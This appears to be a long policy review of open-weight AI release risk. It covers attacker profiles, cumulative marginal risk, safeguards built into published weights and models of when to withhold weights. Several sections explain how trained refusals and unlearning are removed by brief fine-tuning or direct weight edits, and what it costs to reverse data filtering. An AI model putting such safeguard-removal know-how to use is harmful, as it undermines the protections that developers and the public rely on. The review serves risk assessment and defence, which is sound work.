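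Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found little consistency in how they described potential attackers. Magic, an American start-up, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several described no attacker at all. Most of the detailed descriptions came from developers of hosted models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no such descriptions, although they cannot correct a mistaken assumption after release.

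The proposed remedy is a profile with six attributes, each divided into four or five levels:

- technical skill with AI
- prior knowledge of the harmful field
- organisation, from a lone individual to an institution
- equipment and facilities
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from under a day to more than six months

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has very little money but can use a university laboratory, and is willing to spend months on a plan. Asking a model textbook questions would show little about how much it would help this person, because they already know the answers. It would be better to give trained biologists the model and see whether it helps them plan. Another example is a criminal group of five that has moderate funds and good AI skills but knows little about its target, and hopes to be paid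 within a week. For this group, testers should check whether the model speeds up research on the target.

The evidence behind the profiles is thin for the highest levels but better for ordinary terrorism. Zhang cites a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacker in OpenAI's test had at least twenty times that for computing alone, so the test was demanding by that standard.

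A danger still matters, though, even if only a well-funded expert could create it at first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Zhipu, distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. It stresses that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, after which an ordinary user only has to download it.

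### How small additions accumulate

Even when developers estimate marginal risk perfectly, successive releases that each look acceptable can add up to a substantial increase in total risk. Bengio and colleagues warn about this cumulative effect in the *International AI Safety Report*, and Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method.

Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 1% a year, and ten developers in turn publish models that each raise the existing risk by a tenth. These numbers are invented, but repeated increases compound in the same way whatever the figures. The first release takes the risk from 1% to 1.1%, which a regulator might well accept. The tenth adds about 0.24 percentage points, bringing the yearly risk to about 2.6% (1% × 1.1¹⁰). Over a decade at that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%, compared with just under 10% at the original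 level, even though nobody ever decided to accept the total increase.

The example assumes that every release adds risk and that defenses don't improve. Kapoor and colleagues include their fifth step because defenses may improve. If people repair software or improve vaccines faster than models improve, total risk could fall even as developers keep releasing models. A model that only matches its predecessors may also add almost no risk. The argument therefore shows that a series of small marginal risks is not evidence of a small total, but it doesn't show that the total is rising.

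A related complaint is that marginal risk lets each developer use the others' risks to excuse its own. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers to a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The existence of other careless laboratories would hardly excuse it. The discussion under the post includes a case with three developers whose risks are independent and 80% each. If 80% is each one's chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with only two. Each developer can therefore correctly say that its marginal contribution is only 3.2 percentage points.

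Marginal risk already affects company policy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If several companies have such a clause, the least careful company's protections can become the standard for all of them.

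### Fixed baselines and ceilings

One response is to keep the baseline fixed. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) contrast a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used. In the invented example, a regulator using a fixed baseline would see at the tenth release that risk had risen by 1.6 points since the start, while one using a moving baseline would see only the 0.24 points added by that release.

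But a fixed baseline doesn't measure what the tenth developer would achieve by withholding its model. Withholding it would still make a difference of 0.24 points, because the other nine models are already out. The conditions of 2023 are also hard to recreate in a test, because volunteers who are denied chatbots keep what they have learned from them since then.

Another reply is to cap total risk, which is closer to how other dangerous industries work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against criteria for acceptable risk within a stable baseline, whereas many AI organisations rely increasingly on marginal risk. In the example, a 2% cap would allow the first seven releases but block the eighth, which would raise the risk to 2.14%.

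The eighth developer might fairly object that its model raised the risk by the same proportion as the other seven. A ceiling also favors whoever releases first, and a national ceiling does not bind foreign developers. The larger problem is that no one can estimate the yearly risk of an AI-assisted pandemic to within a fraction of a percentage point, so no one could tell which release had exceeded the ceiling. GovAI considers marginal risk generally easier to measure, which helps explain why companies prefer it.

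In practice, developers use capability thresholds as a rough substitute for a ceiling. OpenAI checked gpt-oss against its "High" level, which does not depend on what competitors have released, and also compared it with other open models. A developer that applies both checks cannot publish an extremely dangerous model merely because somebody else has. This protection disappears if the developer relaxes its threshold whenever a competitor crosses it. Tse and colleagues suggest a weaker ceiling, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

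The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to publish one model needs the moving baseline, because it shows what that model would change. A government setting rules for years of releases should use a fixed baseline, or it will approve each small increase in risk without considering the total.

### When a foreign model is already ahead

The moving baseline matters most when comparable models come from countries outside a government's control. This is now the case, as the best Chinese open-weight model currently lags by about three months and the best American one by about six.

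Suppose a hosted model reaches a worrying level of hacking skill in January, a foreign open-weight model reaches it in April, and an American developer is ready to publish an equivalent in July. The US government persuades the developer to withhold it. A foreign intelligence service loses nothing, because it has had the April model for three months. So has a criminal group that owns or can rent enough hardware. Withholding the model mostly affects people who cannot or will not use the foreign one, such as an American agency whose rules forbid it, and many of them would have used the American model for defence.

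There are exceptions. If the American model runs on a single processor while the foreign one needs twenty, withholding the American model could deny the skill to an attacker with little money. The American model might also be better at hacking despite trailing overall. This example assumes how quickly different attackers find substitutes, which is an empirical question.

The conclusion also depends on what the foreign developer does next. If the Chinese government stopped companies from publishing stronger models, the existing ones would remain available, but after about three months of further progress American developers would be releasing models with capabilities that no other open model had. An assessment made in July might then be badly wrong by October. If the American model came first instead, withholding it would keep the capability out of open release for three months, until the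 foreign model arrived.

Tse and colleagues would test models according to how they compare with the best closed models, most intensively those that exceed them and more lightly those well below. This would spare most open-weight developers a lot of work, but the best closed models are a doubtful baseline for misuse risk. Their providers control access to them, so the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of capability adds risk even if a closed model reached it months earlier. In the example, the foreign release in April has the largest marginal risk, and no American rule on publication could have prevented it.

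## Safeguards built into published weights

A developer with a dangerous model could publish a version whose dangerous abilities are missing or locked, rather than publish the model as it is or withhold it. The three main ways to attempt this are to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, to remove dangerous knowledge it has already learned (which researchers call unlearning), and to leave dangerous material out of its training data.

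A safeguard built into open weights should be judged by its tamper resistance, or how well it survives deliberate attempts to train it away. No safeguard can make it impossible to recover a dangerous capability, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch, as Proud and Fram (2026) note in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. The practical goal is therefore to make recovery as difficult as possible without destroying related useful skills.

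### Trained refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on dangerous requests paired with answers that decline them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place. Refusals are therefore the weakest safeguard once users hold the weights, because an attacker only has to undo the change in behavior and can do so with a little further training or a small direct edit to the weights.

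Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested whether developers can harden a model's refusals against attack. They taught versions of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about invented film directors, and trained some of them to withstand direct edits. After such edits, the hardened models still refused at least 89% of the questions, while models with ordinary refusal training refused none. The hardening did not protect against fine-tuning, which broke the refusals of both kinds of model at the smallest amount measured, eight steps (a step is one update of the weights from a small batch of examples).

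Some developers would rather restrict access to hazardous knowledge than have the model refuse. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that gives hazardous answers only after a special marker, which the host's software can insert but a customer's message cannot. This could suit a hosted model with some trusted customers. It offers little protection for published weights, because whoever runs the model controls the software and can insert the marker.

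### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can remove a dangerous ability after tests reveal it. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model further to scramble its internal activity on dangerous text while keeping its activity on other text nearly unchanged. If this really erased the knowledge, an attacker who removed the model's refusals would still not get access to it.

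So far, safeguards built into published weights mostly hide dangerous knowledge rather than removing it. Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best fail after a few hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

Proud and Fram's attempt to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B while keeping Python and Bash shows how difficult it is to remove a single skill. When they edited one of the model's 36 layers, they reached their target in all five runs without exceeding their limits on damage to other skills. But training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in every run. Editing all the layers was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, and in other runs the model lost too much of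 its Bash ability before it had lost enough Perl.

None of the methods tested was at once selective, durable and harmless to neighbouring skills. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and the skills were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so a much larger model might behave differently. Still, the paper concludes that no developer can currently rely on unlearning alone to make an open-weight release safe.

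Defences have also been hard to compare because each study chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is the first common benchmark and tests 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Few developers run such tests before release. Apart from gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

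### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Because knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, an alternative is to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They used a keyword search to flag documents containing at least two terms associated with biological threats. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and kept those it rated harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

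The researchers then asked questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

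Fine-tuning on harmless text made no difference to the filtered models either, but training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text much as RMU does. Users can therefore weaken a safeguard by accident as well as on purpose.

Filtering whole documents is crude because a long, useful article may contain only a few dangerous lines. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical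 exams and did slightly worse on biology. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method.

Despite these ratios, the absolute costs of reversing filtering are small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues, who developed the safeguard, had already conceded that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand.

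They think the data may be the real obstacle. The research data set used in their attacks, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But an attacker might not need data that good, and nobody has worked out how much less effective the attacks would be with lower-quality data.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied a case where the data are easy to get. Protein language models learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with viral proteins in the training data and with them filtered out. Filtering worked better as the models grew. Scaling up gave the filtered models only 36% of the usual improvement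 in predicting viral mutations, but 99% of the usual improvement for other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 in processor time, even in the largest model, and most of the relevant sequences are public. The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for far larger models. Rathi and Radford's results on text are less encouraging, because their larger models needed a smaller fraction of the original training effort to recover. Nobody has published such a test on a model close to the size of Kimi K3.

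### Dangerous information supplied at the time of use

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but a user can still supply information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When given the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstracts, so it complemented filtering, but no combination of the two stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

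Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and that a model without background knowledge may have the same disadvantage as a novice, though they knew of no direct test in large models. The experiment can't settle the question because its designers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. It shows that a filtered model can find an answer in text it is given, which is much easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work with many papers and failed attempts.

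Filtering also does little to curb a model's general tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove, but pick up tendencies like rudeness from text throughout the training data. They also tried teaching their models false information about biological threats, but this failed and often raised the models' scores on the subject.

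Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers seldom disclose enough about their filters for anyone to find out why.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also depends on sorting an enormous amount of text correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous biology, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A looser filter would keep more useful science but let more dangerous text through.

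Modular training tries to get round this. The developer trains on everything but steers what the model learns from dangerous subjects into a separate set of weights, then deletes those weights before release. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the approach and tried it on virology in a model of 700 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues refined it and used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They measured how much biology text an attacker would need to bring the knowledge back, and tested the rival methods in the same way:

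| Method | Text needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| Modular training | 92 million tokens |

Modular training was therefore about as durable as strict filtering. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects for the same loss of biology knowledge, but needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

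Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, took the idea furthest in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds several small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject, alongside a large shared core. Ordinary text trains the core. A virology paper always trains the virology module, and in the main experiment it also trained the core about half the time. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and keep the rest of the model.

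The researchers made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The results closely matched those of separate models trained on filtered data. The developer got five versions from one training run, at a fifth of the cost of training them separately.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. When the researchers labelled only half the data, a GRAM model with its modules deleted predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because it had been trained on all the unlabelled dangerous text. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology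 papers.

A developer could publish the model's weights without the sensitive modules and offer the full version to vetted users on its own servers. People who downloaded the public version couldn't switch the modules back on because they wouldn't have them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentioned the work in July 2026 as a possible way to make open weights safer, although he thinks guardrails are generally very difficult to apply to them.

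The evidence for GRAM is still early. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with only roughly half a million tokens, about 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what they removed. They didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its products and is unsure whether it ever will.

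### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Filtering and modular training both assume that a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. This is partly true in biology. A model can help with school biology, most of medicine and ordinary laboratory work without detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible, much of which is in specialised literature. Separating out this knowledge would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who need some of the same papers, but most users would never notice.

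In cybersecurity, the same skill is often both useful and dangerous, because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw must first find it and understand how someone could exploit it. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmful and legitimate requests use the same technical vocabulary, and the model processes them similarly until its later layers, where the difference in purpose shows. Changes to the model aimed at harmful requests therefore tend to impair its responses to legitimate ones.

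Removing writing about hacking from the training data would not solve this, because a model also learns the skill from ordinary code. To remove the skill, a developer would have to remove much of what makes the model useful. Filtering also works by withholding information, but someone looking for flaws in a program can usually give the model the program itself.

GRAM's success with cybersecurity is weaker evidence than it appears. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the text of security papers, but the researchers did not test whether it became worse at breaking into computers. They acknowledge that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. Casper and colleagues likewise list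 offensive and defensive cyber skills as an open problem for filtering.

A developer whose model has become dangerously good at biology can therefore hope to publish a less dangerous version of it. If the danger is hacking, the developer can't do much to the weights and has to rely on timing or on defences elsewhere.

### The case for safeguards that people can remove

Even refusals may be worth having if they stop opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill and would misuse a model only if that were easy. A state or a well-funded group will remove any safeguard now available, but someone who asks for help in a moment of anger and is refused may not go on to learn how to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

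The main objection is that attackers don't each have to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues warn that attackers can download a version with the safeguards already removed, and the Centre for Future Generations reports hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone.

The same objection applies to filtering, but researchers usually overlook this objection when they report the cost of an attack. Whether restoring a model's dangerous knowledge of biology costs $100 or $100,000, only the first attacker has to pay. Filtering may still deter more people than refusals do, because far fewer have a reason to undo it. Many harmless users want a model that doesn't refuse, which is probably why there are so many altered copies. Hardly anyone outside specialist laboratories wants a model that has relearned how pathogens spread, and a site that hosts models could more easily justify removing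 one.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, as hosted models' refusals did at Hugging Face. Open weights reduce this harm because a security team can remove the refusals itself, but a small company or a school may not know how. Filtering deprives every biologist who downloads the model of some knowledge, though they can recover much of it by giving the model the papers they are working from, a weakness that also helps attackers.

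These drawbacks are easiest to justify when a safeguard requires few resources and covers a narrow subject. Developers can also combine safeguards. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained without medical text could still learn to decline medical questions, and did so about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues made models more resistant to several kinds of attack by adding circuit breaking to filtering.

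The deterrent effect of these safeguards is unknown. It depends on how many would-be attackers give up at the first obstacle and how many look for a copy with the safeguards removed, which developers of open models cannot observe.

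## Who is delayed when weights are withheld

A developer that can't make a dangerous model safe to publish can withhold the weights, usually so that hostile actors get the capability later and defenders have time to prepare. But withholding only delays people who have no other way to get a similar capability. An intelligence agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, so withholding could delay it less than a hospital's security team, which has to do without.

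Commey has turned this argument into a mathematical model, but the idea is older. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They said this depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. They thought publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

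### Three groups and their alternatives

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries are states and well-funded groups that can seek substitutes by stealing weights, training their own model on a hosted model's answers, buying access through intermediaries or waiting for a rival's release. Opportunistic attackers are casual misusers whom even removable safeguards may stop. Defenders are the many people and organisations that find and fix weaknesses, from large companies to volunteers who maintain one piece of free software.

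Defenders differ greatly in what they can use when weights are withheld. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may be more likely than any attacker to make a discovery independently. Other defenders lack even the hardware. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the processors AI needs. A bank elsewhere can rent computing power abroad, but must then send its data there. Adversaries have options that law-abiding defenders don't. Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls in about eight months. This evidence concerns chips rather than models, but anyone who has the chips can run any model they can download or steal.

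Access to a hosted model only partly meets defenders' needs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a supplier or government can revoke that access, and during a break-in at Hugging Face, the hosted models the company tried refused to help.

### Four release policies

Commey compares four things a developer could do with a finished model:

- Controlled access: people use the model through the provider's servers or under a gated arrangement.
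- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes at once, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes at once with few safeguards or none.

### How long each group waits

If the developer chooses controlled access, nobody knows when a group will find an adequate substitute, meaning one that does the particular job well enough. Commey therefore treats the waiting time as random, with an exponential distribution, so the chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long the group has already waited.

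If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate λ_S of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years, while defenders have a rate λ_D of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. The rates of independent routes add up. For example, an adversary with a rate of 0.30 for theft and 0.65 for foreign releases would have a total rate of 0.95.

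The calculation also discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year, so that access a year from now counts for about 30% less than access today. The total access that a group can expect then follows in three steps:

1. A group that finds a substitute after T years and keeps it has e^(−ρT)/ρ years of discounted access. With access from the first day it would have 1/ρ, or 2.86 years.
2. When T is exponential, the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ).
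3. Average discounted access is therefore λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

This comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so adversaries are ahead by 0.18 discounted years, or about two months. Withholding gives adversaries this kind of advantage if and only if λ_S is larger than λ_D.

The advantage is an average, and at these rates defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time. It also doesn't show that publishing is better, since adversaries who wait a year are still worse off than those who can download the model today. Commey says that withholding may be the right choice even when it delays defenders more than adversaries.

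### What publication adds for each group

A government may care less about a group's total access than about what the group can do on a particular date, such as a year from now. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If q is how useful the model would be to the group, publication raises the group's expected capability at that point by q × e^(−λt).

If the model is equally useful to both, publication adds more to whichever group finds substitutes more slowly. In the baseline that is the defenders, but Commey also gives two counterexamples. All the figures below are for one year after release:

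| Case | λ_S | λ_D | Usefulness to adversaries | Usefulness to defenders | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Model is far more useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes in this model, so publication gives them nearly the full value of q, which is more than either of the other groups gains in the baseline. Comparing only adversaries and defenders is therefore not enough to justify publishing.

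Whether publication helps adversaries or defenders more also depends on the period considered. In the full baseline, the AI model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, publication helps adversaries more for roughly the first seven months and defenders more after that. Two officials who accept the same figures could therefore disagree about release if one is worried about the next few months and the other about the next few years.

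If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute for a model, withholding the weights is justified only if it prevents enough misuse by other people and enough permanent damage to outweigh what defenders lose.

If adversaries have yet to find a substitute, there may be a break-even rate of substitution, at which controlled access and open release are equally valuable. Commey derives it for a simplified case in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Faster substitution makes controlled access less valuable and leaves the value of open release unchanged, so there is at most one such rate. It is λ_S = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ is the advantage of controlled access when adversaries have no substitutes at all, divided by the total discounted harm that adversaries would add if they had the capability from the first day.

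For example, if θ is 0.5, the break-even rate is 0.35, and open release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within about three years on average. If θ is 0.9, they would have to find one in under four months on average. If θ is 1 or more, withholding is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes, because the other drawbacks of open release outweigh its benefits. If θ is zero or less, open release is at least as good as withholding even when adversaries have no substitutes.

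### When a head start works

The defender-first window comes from software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to write a patch before publishing the details. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) showed that makers typically patch later than is best for society. A public body that sets the deadline should therefore shorten it so that makers patch sooner.

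A window for an AI model protects people only if the selected defenders finish their work in time. They have to put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Commey writes μ (mu) for the rate at which defenders finish and τ (tau) for the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute, assuming the window never closes. The second part is the chance that either defenders finish or adversaries find a substitute before the window closes.

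Suppose defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries find substitutes in three months on average (λ_S = 4), and the window lasts a year. The chance of success is 11%, and even an endless window would barely improve it. If defenders take about five months instead (μ = 2.5), the chance of success rises to 31%, even with a three-month window. Speeding up defenders can therefore help far more than lengthening the window.

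An average wait of three months is close to the current lag between hosted and open-weight models, but the exponential distribution fits that lag poorly. It implies a 28% chance that adversaries have a substitute within the first month, while every major open-weight release in Raschka's comparison came out at least 64 days after an equally capable hosted model. If the substitute arrived after exactly three months, the faster defenders would succeed 46% of the time instead of 31%. But theft doesn't follow a release schedule and could happen in the first week.

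Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues are more optimistic about head starts in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026). In their game, attackers and defenders race to find the same software flaws. Defenders must write, test and ship a patch and then wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit, which they can sometimes derive from the patch. Giving both sides a better model at once therefore leads to more attacks and leaves defenders hardly better off. In the simulations, a head start for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which model the developer was releasing. For Claude Mythos Preview, the hosted model that Anthropic first gave to selected defenders in spring 2026, the best head start was about 168 days and reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth.

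But Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers can't get a comparable model until the developer publishes. Open-weight models are about three months behind, so attackers could have one well before day 168. The speeds of attack and defence in the game are also rough guesses from GPT-5.1 playing five kinds of security expert.

In practice, defenders are often slow to fix flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its early-access programme for Mythos Preview, reports that the company had disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers by late May, and that they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time. By November 2, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). These numbers understate progress, since many of the reports were recent and some maintainers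 fix flaws without announcing it.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic says that business customers using a less capable public model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The value of μ therefore depends heavily on which defenders a developer selects. A window limited to large companies could give them enough time to patch but end before the volunteers who maintain widely used software have caught up. A leak could also end the window early. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview soon after its limited release, apparently without using it for attacks. Neither mathematical model accounts for leaks of this kind.

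### What happened to defenders without access

The early access programme also provides some evidence on whether withholding delays defenders without access. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American organisations that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies that Anthropic's terms excluded. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese companies, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

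The Chinese companies had substitutes, but not adequate ones. GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models at the time, scored 21.4 on a test of developing exploits, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2. A defender can therefore have a capable open-weight model and still be waiting, in Commey's sense, for one that is good enough at the job.

Independent researchers had no access either. Many earn money by finding flaws in large companies' software, and they were now competing with those companies' own AI-assisted teams. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on those companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Companies without access to the restricted model may therefore have received some of its benefit.

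These results fit the claim that withholding delays excluded defenders, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because Anthropic chose which organisations took part and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. Counting disclosed flaws also doesn't measure how many users installed the patches. The argument also depends on how long sophisticated adversaries took to find a substitute, which the study doesn't measure.

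### Which policy comes out best

To compare all four policies, Commey adds up the benefits of access and subtracts the harm from misuse and delay, plus a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. In this calculation, a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. The length of the window is not a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed.

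Because the baseline values are illustrative, Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread across a chosen range for each input, and then did the same with wider ranges:

| Best policy | Share of combinations, main ranges | Share, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
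| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations. The 43.6% figure for safeguarded release therefore depends on where Commey set the limits. It isn't the probability that safeguarded release is the right choice, because nobody knows how likely each combination is in reality. The defender-first window is best in 642 combinations, but its margin is negligible in 118 of them.

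The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversaries' substitution speed relative to defenders' goes from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest. It rises from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse goes from its lowest quarter to its highest. The number of casual attackers and the harm they do therefore matter more in this comparison than the speed of sophisticated attackers, even though the argument about delay is mostly about that speed.

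Another important input is how much protection each additional defender contributes. Safeguarded open weights are best in 60.4% of combinations when that is high and 26.8% when it is low. Minimally restricted weights are seldom best, largely because Commey's baseline assumes that default safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model only 13% less useful to defenders. Neither figure comes from data, and if safeguards deterred few people, they might not be worth the loss of usefulness to defenders.

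### Assumptions that could change the answer

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But a Chinese open-weight model, probably the most important substitute at the end of 2026, becomes available to both on the same day. If such a release happens after four months on average, in addition to the baseline routes, the adversaries' advantage shrinks from 0.18 discounted years to about 0.01, or five days. If a rule prevented defenders from using the Chinese model, the advantage would instead grow to 0.72 years. Defenders' main problem may then be whether they can run, and are allowed to use, models that are already public.

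Opportunistic attackers can also use a foreign release. Commey assumes that controlled access prevents 96% of the misuse they would commit with minimally restricted weights. This is plausible for the first model with a dangerous capability, but much less plausible once people can download or cheaply rent an equivalent. The calculation then overstates how effective withholding is.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to counting some of these substitutes. They think researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good objection when other developers might agree to wait, but it has little force when a substitute can already be downloaded or when the concern is theft. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers,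 since many others have less AI talent and computing power.

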